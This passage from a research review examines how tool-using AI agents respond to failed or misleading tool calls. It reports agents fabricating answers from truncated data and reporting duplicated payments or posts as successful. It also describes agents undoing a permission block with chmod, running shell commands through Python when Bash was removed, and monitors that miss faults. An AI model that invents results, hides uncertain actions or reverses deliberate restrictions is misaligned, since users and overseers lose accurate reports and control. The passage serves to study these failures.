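C3's guidance to retry could duplicate a write if the call that appeared to fail had actually succeeded. C3 also copies a tool's text into a user message, where models give it more authority, and the study did not test whether an attacker could exploit this.

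### Why small models repeat a failed call

The larger models in these experiments mostly repeated calls too rarely, but very small models repeat them too often. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) traced this to the text of the failed call. The experiment tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Each failing call contained a typical mistake, such as a missing argument or a date in the wrong format.

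Instead of only watching what the models did, Gumaan calculated how probable the exact text of the failed call was as the next output, before and after the failure entered the conversation. If $a$ is that text, the corrective gain is

$$G = \log p(a \mid \text{before the attempt}) - \log p(a \mid \text{after the failure})$$

A positive gain means that seeing the failure made the model less likely to repeat the call, which is the purpose of showing it. The gain was negative for all six models, by about one unit of natural logarithm per token (a word or piece of a word), which multiplies the odds of each token by 2.8. Among four candidate calls, one of them correct, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

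The model may repeat a failed call because it fails to understand the error, or because it copies text already in its context. To separate these explanations, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply, such as "Call recorded." Any rise in the probability of repeating the call then comes from the call's presence alone ($\Delta_{\text{copy}}$). Restoring the real error shows how much the message adds ($\Delta_{\text{sem}}$), and the total effect is the sum of the two, $-G = \Delta_{\text{copy}} + \Delta_{\text{sem}}$. For the largest model, the log-probability of repeating the call rose by 11.67 with the neutral reply and by a further 2.24 with the real error. Across the models, copying accounted for 83% of the effect.

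Rewriting the error message didn't help much, as expected if copying is the cause. A shorter error, a longer one with a corrective hint, and an instruction not to repeat failed calls all had no detectable effect on the probability of repetition. Quoting the failed call inside the error, as Python's error traces often do, made repetition slightly more likely, and a second identical failure made it much more likely. Replacing the call with a short description, such as the tool's name and a statement that an argument was badly formatted, removed 76% of the effect. Even "attempt 1 failed" was enough, though it gives the model no information to help it write a better call.

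Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks:

| What the harness does after a failure | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Deletes the call and the error | 80% | 33% |
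| Keeps both, but blocks the model from writing the same text again | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed exchange caused the most repetition. It restored the exact conversation that had produced the bad call, and the model always chose its most probable next token, so it usually produced the call again. An agent that samples its output would vary more. C2 avoids this by leaving a note in place of the failed exchange.

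Less repetition did not mean more success. In one task, the model made the same invalid `write_file` call five times in a row. When the harness blocked that exact text, the model made the same call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. The instruction not to repeat raised success by 17 points without clearly reducing repetition, and Gumaan offers no firm explanation. The success figures are weak evidence because they come from only 24 tasks and one tiny model.

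The copying effect does not carry over to larger models. Woo and colleagues calculated the same gain for most of their models and found it positive on average, meaning that seeing a failure usually made those models less likely to repeat the call. The gain was negative in only about 12% of cases, so when a large model gets stuck in a loop, copying may not be the cause.

### Should the failure stay in the conversation?

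Many practitioners say it does. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), based on experience building the agent Manus, advises developers to leave failed actions and their errors in place, because a model can't adapt to a mistake that is no longer in its context. Leaving them in place can also save money, because a model provider can reuse its processing of a conversation as long as the earlier part has not changed. At the prices Ji quotes, reused input cost a tenth as much as new input.

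The post gives no measurements for its advice on failures, but the later experiments largely support it for models above a few billion parameters. Keeping the failed exchange was essential for the two Llama models and made little difference to most others in the invented scenarios. It is less clear whether the advice reduces processing. At the step right after a failure, C3 required slightly more new processing than C2, because it keeps the tool result and adds a note. Any saving would have to come later in the conversation, where Woo and colleagues did not measure it.

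Ji also warns that models imitate patterns in their context, as when an agent reviewing 20 résumés starts to repeat similar actions. A series of identical failed calls is also a pattern, so the two pieces of advice conflict precisely when an agent is stuck. Gumaan's results for a very small model favour keeping a description of the failure and dropping the call's exact text, but having several of its own failures in context in full was one of the few things that made Llama-3.1-8B stop.

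### The role attached to the text

C3 puts the error in a user message, and part of its effect may come from that role. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested roles more directly, but with reasoning mistakes instead of failed tool calls. They planted a false claim in a model's reasoning, for example that 5 × 16 = 96, and asked the model to check its work. In the other conditions, they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user message, a tool result or a block of stored memory in a system message. They counted how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

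| Model and task | In its own reasoning only | Also as a user message | Also as a tool result | Also as stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

At least one outside role produced a significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Repetition alone does not explain the gain, since a second copy inside the model's own reasoning added only about 7 points in a control experiment.

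The effect is much greater on what the model points out than on whether it gets the answer right. Models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the false claim, and changes in final-answer accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. The result also can't be applied directly to tool errors, which already come from outside the model's reasoning. But it does show that the effect of the tool role varies by model. The tool role worked about as well as the user role for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but did almost nothing for Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic.

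There is also no single best role to use instead. Stored memory in a system message did best on most of the arithmetic tests. But Woo and colleagues cite an engineering report by Bui in which reminders to a coding agent worked worse in the system role than in the user role. They also found that a note in a system message did not make Llama-3.1-8B stop.

Some of this variation comes from how each model's software writes out the roles. For instance, Gemma 3 has no tool role, and Gemma 4 places tool results inside the model's own turn. The same list of messages may therefore reach two models as quite different text.

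### Reminders after repeated failures

Many harnesses step in when an agent gets stuck. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact rule for its harness, which counts consecutive calls with the same tool name and identical arguments. After five identical failures, the harness inserts a reminder containing the tool's name, the number of attempts, the warning "Repeating it will NOT work", and an instruction to read the error and try something different. After eight identical failures, it ends the run. Denials do not count as failures.

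Fan and colleagues used the same reminder in all 176 of their experimental settings, so their results cannot show whether it helps. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues surveyed similar features, the retry and error handlers in Claude Code and in kits from Google, OpenAI and LangChain, and found no controlled evaluation of any of them.

The other experiments offer some evidence of how such a reminder would work. It sensibly leaves out the failed arguments, since another copy would make a very small model more likely to repeat them. But it arrives late, when the conversation already contains five copies. The count can also miss repeated calls with trivial changes, such as the pieces of the error message that Qwen2.5-0.5B added to its call. The reminder's claim that repeating the call will not work may also be false if the error comes from a service that is about to recover.

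The harness enforces the hard limit of eight regardless of how the model interprets its input. For models like Llama-3.1-8B, which kept calling tools after being told directly to stop, this limit is a more reliable safeguard than an instruction.

### Training a model to diagnose the failure

All of these methods change what the model reads, whereas Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, trained the model itself. They took records of successful tool use and broke one call in each, by choosing the wrong tool, corrupting an argument, repeating a call or making calls in the wrong order. Another language model wrote the error that the tool might have returned. The training example then continued with a short diagnosis and the original, correct call.

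They trained three small models on about 5,000 such examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The reward depended on the diagnosis, the corrected call and the final answer, with penalties for missing or superfluous calls. On about 1,000 test cases, repair rates rose as follows:

| Model | Repaired at the first attempt | Repaired in at least one of five attempts |
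|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% to 4.7% | 6.8% to 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.4% to 9.3% | 8.0% to 11.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.6% to 14.9% | 10.6% to 19.5% |

The five attempts were separate tries at the same case, so the last column does not describe an agent that learns from five failures in a row. The researchers also tested less resource-intensive methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Prompting the model to reflect raised the five-attempt figure to 12.6%, and training it to imitate the corrected examples raised it to 16.9%.

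These gains start from a very low base, and the trained models still failed to repair most calls. The test calls were also broken in the same ways as the training examples. The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard gives better evidence that the skill carries over. Accuracy there rose from 5.1% to 7.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 11.0% to 14.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.3% to 20.8% for Qwen3-4B. The improvement was smallest on tasks with a missing function, and Su and colleagues suggest that choosing the right tool remains harder than repairing an argument.

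*ReGRPO* (2026) describes a similar method in which a larger model, GPT-4o by default, writes the diagnoses for the training examples. Each diagnosis must follow a fixed three-part format, which is meant to keep the agent from learning to produce false explanations for a failure.

Both methods teach a model to follow an error with a correction. In every training example from Su and colleagues, at least one valid tool call is available, so the training gives no practice in recognising an unrecoverable error and stopping.

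## What goes wrong when a tool does not say clearly that it failed?

A tool can return incomplete or corrupted data as if the call had succeeded, and the agent may not realise that there is a problem to deal with. After a timeout, the agent knows that no answer arrived, but not whether the tool sent the email or charged the card before the connection dropped.

### A total that left out half the rows

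Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a testbed called RetryRealistic, in which agents work with real files, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted shell. Each of its 30 tasks has a known correct answer and an alternative route to it. In a faulted run, the software makes one chosen call fail in one of nine ways:

- A timeout, a network error or a locked database is temporary, and each repeat of the call has a 50% chance of succeeding.
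- A denied permission, a required login, a missing resource or a script that exits with an error code is permanent, and the same call always fails again.
- Malformed output and "partial success", which returns only part of the data, are also permanent, but the call appears to have worked.

Four agents completed 2,100 faulted runs. A judge model compared each final answer with the known correct answer and labelled it correct, fabricated (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value) or an honest failure (the agent reported that the data was unavailable, or gave no result).

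| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

In one case, a tool returned only half of the rows an agent needed to calculate total revenue. The agent added those rows correctly but wrongly reported the result as "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750, and a user reading the agent's answer would have no reason to suspect that about a third of the revenue was missing.

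This agent calculated the figure from data a tool had returned rather than making it up. The "fabricated" label covers both this kind of mistake and invented results, so the rates in the table overstate how often agents invent results.

Truncated data was the worst of the nine faults, leading to a fabricated answer in 38.3% of runs. A denied permission did so in 15.3% of runs and usually ended in an honest failure (78.1%). The true rate for truncated data is probably higher, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault occurred, it changed nothing, for example when the result had only one row.

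Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault determines how an agent fails more than the model does. This conclusion is less certain than the effect of truncated data. The fault type explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%, so neither predicts much alone. DeepSeek-V4 also fabricated less than a third as often as any other agent.

### The same failure with three different replies

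The nine faults affect different tools at different points, so comparing them can't show that the returned content causes the fabrication. So in 27 tasks, the researchers made the same call fail at the same point each time and varied only the content it returned.

| Reply to the failed call | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
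| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A plain statement that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

When the tool plainly said that the data was unavailable instead of returning partial data, correct answers mostly replaced fabricated ones, presumably because the agent now had a reason to look for the alternative route. Agents admitted that they could not answer about as often as before. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25% to zero. Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%, so the smallest model often asserted a wrong answer even after being told the data was unavailable.

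With permanent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, while those that repeated it three or more times fabricated in 7.0% and failed honestly in 82.2%. This suggests that agents don't fabricate because they have tried everything else and failed. Kaynar and colleagues call the pattern silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts bad data when it first sees it and builds its answer on it.

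However, the counts don't show that retrying protects against fabrication. A truncated result doesn't look like a failure, so runs with truncated data fall into the low-retry group almost automatically. When the researchers counted only repeats of the damaged calls, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. The other 55 runs are too few for a comparison, and in this testbed a repeat would have returned damaged data again.

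### What reduced fabrication

The researchers also ran the full set of tasks with several changes to the agent or its supervision.

| Setting | Correct | Fabricated, all faults | Fabricated, truncated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Instruction never to fabricate | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| No written reasoning before each action | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |
| Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |
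| Monitor without its final check by a model | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |

The instruction required agents to report unavailable data and never give a value that no tool had returned. It worked best when the tool had reported an error, cutting fabrication from 15% to 6% after a denied permission. It did not help with truncated data, because an agent that treats the data as complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

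Removing the written reasoning barely changed the number of correct answers but turned many honest failures into fabrications. Writing out its reasoning apparently gives an agent a chance to note that a result looks incomplete before using it. Even with reasoning, agents fabricated in well over a third of the runs with truncated data.

The monitor combines a second, stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) with ordinary code. Once an error appears, the model reviews each step and may send the agent up to five corrections per run. When the agent submits its answer, the code extracts the main figures and raises an objection if none of them appears in any tool result. The code also recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. Finally, the model checks whether the answer addresses the question. After an objection, the agent can revise its answer once.

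An early version of the monitor asked its model whether an answer was made up. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones, so the researchers moved most of the checking into code. The later version increased the share of correct answers for three of the four agents. For the fourth, Claude Haiku 4.5, correct answers fell by 5.7 points and fabrication fell by 6.9 points. Some of the correct answers lost across the agents were totals that the recalculation had misread. The monitor's model was stronger than any of the agents, so part of the improvement may come from its advice rather than the checks.

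In 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data, the monitor never intervened, because it activated only after a visible error. The code can't detect the mistake either, since $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

For denied permissions only, Kaynar and colleagues also removed the testbed's usual block on `chmod`, a command that changes file permissions. The software had made a file unreadable, and an agent with a shell could now reverse this. DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. The testbed counts this repair as a success, although on a real system somebody may have set the permission on purpose.

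### Do agents notice that the data is wrong?

When an agent fabricates an answer, the answer alone doesn't show whether the agent missed the problem or noticed it and carried on. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured noticing separately from recovery, using 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The software injected one fault per trial, either loud (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter) or quiet (the call succeeded but returned a wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list missing an item). A judge model, which was not told whether a fault had occurred, read the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

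Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% with a quiet one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked properly, so some of the quiet faults they seemed to detect may be coincidence. The three loud faults had nearly identical rates, although they require quite different responses. All three produce an error message, whereas spotting a wrong value requires comparing it with something else, such as noticing that the reported fuel level exceeds the size of the tank.

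Kraishan compared three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing written reasoning increased fabrication, which seems to conflict with this result, but they switched reasoning off within the same agent, while Kraishan compared separately trained models. Kraishan's method also counts a problem as unnoticed if the agent doesn't mention it, which may undercount what models notice when they do much of their thinking privately.

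Recovery from faults was harder to measure. Kraishan compared the final state of each faulted run with that of a fault-free run of the same model and task, but two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Against that baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. A measure this noisy can hide small effects, which may be one reason Woo and colleagues saw no benefit from their guidance on these tasks. It can also count failures caused by quiet faults as recoveries, because an agent that reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user changes nothing in the environment.

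Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found a larger difference between visible and hidden faults. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 base tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task has a fault-free version and four faulty versions, in which the tool returns either an explicit error or corrupted data, and the fault is either temporary or permanent. If the fault is temporary, repeating the call returns the right data. The corrupted results include a price of −$50, a count of 10 beside an empty list, and Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing.

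The table gives the share of tasks completed by five of the nine models. The warning in the last column tells the agent that tools may return unexpected data and that it should consider whether the values make sense.

| Model | No fault | Temporary error | Temporary bad data | Temporary bad data, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% | 6% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71% | 60% | 7% | 43% |
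| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 68% | 12% | 26% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 60% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42% | 42% | 3% | 10% |

Zhu and colleagues also report a recovery rate, which measures how often the agent dealt with the fault properly, regardless of how the rest of the task went. With the warning, the nine models recovered from 81% of temporary errors but only about 28% of cases of temporary bad data. The gap was smaller for permanent faults, at 38% for errors and 18% for bad data, because agents already handled permanent errors poorly. The average gap across temporary and permanent faults was 37 percentage points.

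The warning helped the stronger models a great deal, but Kraishan's instruction to check after every call whether the result was as expected had no effect. With quiet faults, agents noticed a problem in 60.6% of trials without that instruction and 59.6% with it. Kraishan tested it only on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, which already caught most quiet faults without it. Zhu and colleagues also designed their corrupted data so that common sense would expose it. An agent can use common sense to reject a negative price, but it can't tell by inspecting a figure of $32,000 that it should have been $48,750.

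Larger models don't necessarily fix the problem. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success on tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery. These are rough estimates because the models come from several developers and differ in more than size.

### Attaching a notice to suspect results

Other software can check tool results for bad data that an agent might miss. *Outcome Monitors* describes a system that learns from fault-free runs what each tool normally returns, such as which fields are always present, which numbers are always positive, and which fields repeat an argument of the call. When a result breaks one of these patterns, the system leaves the result unchanged but attaches a notice, which the paper calls a receipt. In one example, a weather tool returned text where the temperature should have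 been a whole number. The receipt named the tool and the field, gave the expected and actual types, and listed two tools the agent could call next.

In an audit on ToolMaze, the detector flagged 79.6% of corrupted results and 1.4% of sound ones. Another experiment attached a generic warning to every tool result, sound or not, with or without the list of tools. Agents completed 29 of 114 tasks with no warning, 30 with the warning alone and 43 with both. The improvement evidently came from listing the actions the agent could take, as it did with the list of allowed commands in the text-adventure experiment.

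The benefit of receipts depends on whether the fault stops the agent from finishing. In a simulated shop, receipts raised the number of tasks DeepSeek V4 Flash completed from 6 to 20 out of 50 when an order had an impossible status. When the payment no longer matched the item total, the model completed 35 out of 50 with or without receipts. Receipts can also distract the agent. On 114 fault-free ToolMaze runs, they were followed by five extra successes and five extra failures.

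The detector did much worse on faults that somebody else had designed. This test used a published taxonomy of failures in a working agent system, including one in which the agent read a saved error page as content and wrote a confident analysis from it. The detector caught about 46% of these faults, but it caught none of the truncated results, of which there were eight with each of two models. Agents, Kaynar and colleagues' monitor and this detector thus all miss truncated results. Every value in a truncated result can be normal, and usually only the tool can report that it left rows out.

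### Answers with no tool result behind them

Some agents report results without running any tool, which is fabrication in the strict sense. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined records of 13 agents working with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The share of records containing such fabricated results ranged from 0 to 42.5% depending on the model, and these figures are lower bounds.

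The main cause of the fabrication was the harness, which let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same output. If the output included a final answer, the harness accepted it and never ran the call. So if a model wrote a weather request and then guessed the weather, the harness returned the guess as the result. The models were mostly older ones such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A harness that stops the model after each tool call would prevent this form of fabrication.

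Gurram also tested calls that succeed but have a wrong argument. After the model wrote its first call, the software changed one argument to another valid value, such as London to Manchester. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The agent could have caught the substitution by comparing the city in the result with the city in the request, but it usually didn't.

### Did the payment go through?

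Suppose an agent has to charge a customer €120 for an invoice. It has two tools, `create_charge` and `list_charges`, and its call to `create_charge` times out. There are at least three possible explanations, and the error text is the same for all of them:

| What happened | What `list_charges` shows a few seconds later | Result if the agent charges again |
|---|---|---|
| The request never reached the payment service | No charge | One charge of €120 |
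| The service charged the customer, but its reply was lost | One charge | Two charges |
| The service is still processing the request | No charge yet | Two charges, once the original goes through |

For a call that only reads data, the obvious response is to retry. If each retry succeeds with probability 0.5, as after a temporary fault in RetryRealistic, at least one of $n$ retries succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^n$, which is 50% for one retry, 75% for two and 87.5% for three. The formula assumes that the retries are independent and that the fault is temporary. If the fault is permanent, every retry fails.

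With payments, the formula is misleading because it counts confirmations and not charges. Suppose that half of all requests that time out have charged the customer anyway. The first request has timed out, so there is a 50% chance that the customer has already paid. A retry has a 50% chance of going through with a confirmation and a further 25% chance of timing out but charging the customer, which makes 75%. The chance that both requests charge the customer is therefore 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5%. The same calculation for more retries, stopping at the first confirmation, gives:

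| Retries allowed | Chance of a confirmation | Chance of charging the customer more than once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 63.3% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 66.4% |

More retries make a confirmation more likely, but they also make a double charge more likely.

A more careful agent calls `list_charges` before it retries. This works if only the reply was lost, because the charge is on the list. But the list is empty both when the request never arrived and when it is still in progress, so the agent can't tell these two cases apart. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this can lead to a double charge. An agent that always completes the task when the request never arrived must resend the request at some point. If the original request is delayed past that point, the agent has seen exactly the same things, so it resends the request there too and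 charges the customer twice. Checking is enough only if the agent knows the longest possible delay and waits that long first.

An idempotency key lets an agent safely retry a charge without knowing whether an earlier attempt succeeded. The key is a string that identifies the intended operation, such as "invoice-1042", and the agent sends it with the charge. The service carries out the operation at most once per key. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the existing charge instead of creating another, even if the retry arrives before the original request. The agent can therefore retry until it gets a confirmation, and the formula $1 - 0.5^n$ again describes what the user cares about. This works only if the first request and every retry carry the same key.

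### How often agents duplicate an action

To measure duplicates, Li built LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for payments, email, support tickets, social posts, databases and software deployment. A ledger records every action that takes effect, so an accidental second charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later. Across 25,930 episodes, the study tested nine models, some of them also in three commercial or open harnesses.

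The six strongest models almost always handled a lost reply correctly, checking before they retried and duplicating the action in only 0.5% of episodes. The duplication rate was 8% when the service returned HTTP 500 although the action had succeeded, and 56% when the original request was still in progress. It was highest, at 74%, when the network delivered one request twice, which produces no error and which nothing the model does after the call can prevent.

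Some agents waited before retrying, but they waited too briefly or timed the wait from the wrong moment. The delayed requests took effect after 90 seconds, and all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the request produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these cases involved a list that updates with a delay. The agents had allowed time for the list to update, but had not considered that the original request might not have taken effect yet.

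Agents sometimes did worse when they could check what had happened to an action. They duplicated about 30% of actions that they could look up afterwards but had no key for, compared with 13% of actions that they could not look up at all. When they could not check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate for requests still in progress, at 25%. It was the quickest model to hand a problem back to the user in Xu and Wu's experiment, and that tendency may have helped it here.

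These rates come from episodes where the software injected a fault, so they don't show how often agents duplicate real payments. They may also be lower than for ordinary instructions, because every task ended with a request that each action happen exactly once. Without that sentence, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% after faults that an immediate check could resolve, mostly among the weaker models.

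### Keys, waiting and automatic retries

At first, only the payment service and one social platform in LIMBO accepted idempotency keys. Li then made every action that could be duplicated accept one, and ran four of the models again.

| Fault | Duplicates, keys on few actions | Duplicates, keys on all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| HTTP 500, but the action succeeded | 21% | 6% |
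| Timeout, request still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents attached a key in 98% of episodes without being told to. Most of the remaining duplicates for delayed requests came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key. In two cases the agent created a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the action happened twice. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

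Whether an agent reuses the right key can depend on how another key is labelled. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one they should have ignored. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time. A harness could avoid the problem by storing one key for each intended action and attaching it to every attempt.

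Waiting is an alternative only when delays are short and predictable. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking resulted in each action being done exactly once in 99% of episodes. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of episodes, and episodes took 50 simulated minutes on average. Keys attached by the harness achieved 94% in a minute and a half.

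Automatic retries by software running below the model caused the most harm. In LIMBO, a common default of up to three retries reduced the share of episodes in which every action was done exactly once from 72% to 50%. This happened because the software repeated actions that had already succeeded, without giving the model a chance to check whether they had.

A safeguard described as more reliable than it was also led to more duplicate requests. Li's harness sent the model a message saying that it would check any identical retry before allowing it. With this assurance, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator less often after a delayed request (in 3% of episodes instead of 12%), and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The harness did run the check, but it could not detect the pending request any better than the model could.

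Users would rarely learn about a duplicate from the agent. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. In one such episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a software release on LinkedIn, but the request timed out. The model looked at the list of recent posts, published the announcement again and reported success. Once 90 seconds had passed, the original post appeared as well.

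## When do agents fall back on the shell or write their own code?

Coding agents usually fall back on the shell, which also lets them run code they have written. In the Lisbon task, for example, an agent that gets no answer from `get_expenses` might request the records with `curl`, a command that sends web requests.

Much shell use happens without a tool failing first. Many agents use the shell from their first action, because they prefer it or have no other tool. Usage statistics count this together with fallback after a failure, so they can't show how often failures cause agents to switch to the shell. To measure fallback, researchers have to break or remove a tool and watch what the agent does instead, which few have done. Most of the evidence comes from comparing agents that have only a shell with agents that have typed tools, which have a name and a fixed set of inputs (`get_expenses`,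 for example).

### Why the shell is the usual fallback

A shell can do most of what narrower tools do. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, inspected 100 actions by coding agents that worked entirely in Python. An agent with only Bash could have done 97 of them, with a command or by writing and running a Python script. The other three were too garbled to interpret. Typed tools for searching, viewing and editing code have Bash equivalents, such as `grep` and `sed`. This holds less well outside coding, where a shell can replace a tool such as `get_expenses` only if it can reach the expense service and has a login for it.

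Developers also train frontier models to use Bash as a native way of acting, according to *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh et al., 2026). Shell tools accounted for 79.8% of calls in *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of realistic agent tasks. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak et al., 2026) tested two open models in Claude Code, and Bash's share of calls depended on the work. It was 51% to 88% on one set of data-analysis tasks, but only 21% for one model on software engineering, where the agent also used tools for reading and editing files.

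Shell use also depends on which tools an agent has. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that OpenHands, a coding agent with few specialised tools, used Bash more often than MASAI, which has many, regardless of the language model. The agents studied used Bash mostly to run Python files. All these figures measure routine use of the shell, not fallback after a tool error.

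### Taking away Bash or Python

The closest thing to a direct test of fallback is *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in which a network of government AI safety institutes tested two unnamed models, E and F, on cybersecurity puzzles from the Cybench and Intercode benchmarks. The agents normally had separate tools for Bash commands, Python scripts and text editing. The testers disabled either the Bash tools or the Python tool but left both programs installed on the machine. The agents' instructions still described the disabled tools as available.

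Without the Python tool, both models ran Python from Bash. Without Bash, they wrote Python scripts that launched shell commands through the standard modules `subprocess` and `os`. Removing Bash also led Model F to use the text editor nearly twice as often as before, and Model E seven times as often.

Success fell only slightly overall. Model E's success fell most when it had no Bash, while Model F did about equally well without either tool. The workarounds used far more tokens, though. On Intercode, removing the Python tool added 604 million tokens to Model E's total (a 13-fold increase) and 372 million to Model F's (120-fold). These figures imply that Model F started from about 3 million tokens and Model E from nearly 50 million, so the absolute increases are the better comparison.

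Model E may have difficulty partly because it often repeats calls, which makes an agent slow to find another approach. Even with every tool available, it made an identical call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of runs, compared with 12.4% for Model F.

The exercise shows that agents can fall back on a shell or interpreter, but not what prompts them to. Both models sometimes called the missing tool, probably because the instructions mentioned it, and would then have received an error. They could also have switched without a failed call after noticing that the tool wasn't on their list. The testers did not vary the error text. The test was also easy, because the shell tool gave access to Python and the Python tool gave access to the shell. The report suggests uninstalling Python in future tests.

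A shell doesn't help a model that can't express its intentions in shell commands. In one condition of the harness study by Fan and colleagues, Bash replaced the typed tools for files, search and web pages. The smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, kept calling tools that didn't exist. On command-line tasks, 66% of its runs ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. The model never had the typed tools in those runs, so they didn't test fallback directly, but they show how it can fail when a model has learned one set of actions and can't translate them into another.

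### Shell-only agents compared with typed tools

Mak and colleagues compared interfaces on two sets of office tasks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software firm, with 174 tasks that involve file sharing, chat and simulated coworkers. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The table gives the average score, which includes partial credit, and the estimated cost per task.

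| Tools available | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% ($1.20) | 45.3% ($0.66) | 41.1% ($0.73) | 39.8% ($0.52) |
| Typed tools and Bash | 67.2% ($0.55) | 66.3% ($0.60) | 47.2% ($0.60) | 45.5% ($0.42) |
| Bash only | 69.4% ($0.37) | 67.1% ($0.56) | 48.5% ($0.48) | 44.6% ($0.40) |
| Programs that can only call typed tools | 52.9% ($0.64) | 45.1% ($0.54) | 40.1% ($0.61) | 37.8% ($0.48) |

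Bash alone beat typed tools for both models on both benchmarks, and adding typed tools to Bash brought no detectable gain. TheAgentCompany has no typed tools for language models, so the researchers wrote 60, which cover the services the tasks need but not everything a shell can reach. Some of the large gap on that benchmark is therefore probably due to Bash letting agents do more, rather than being a better way to do the same things. On APEX-Agents, which comes with its own typed tools, the gap was only 5 to 7 points.

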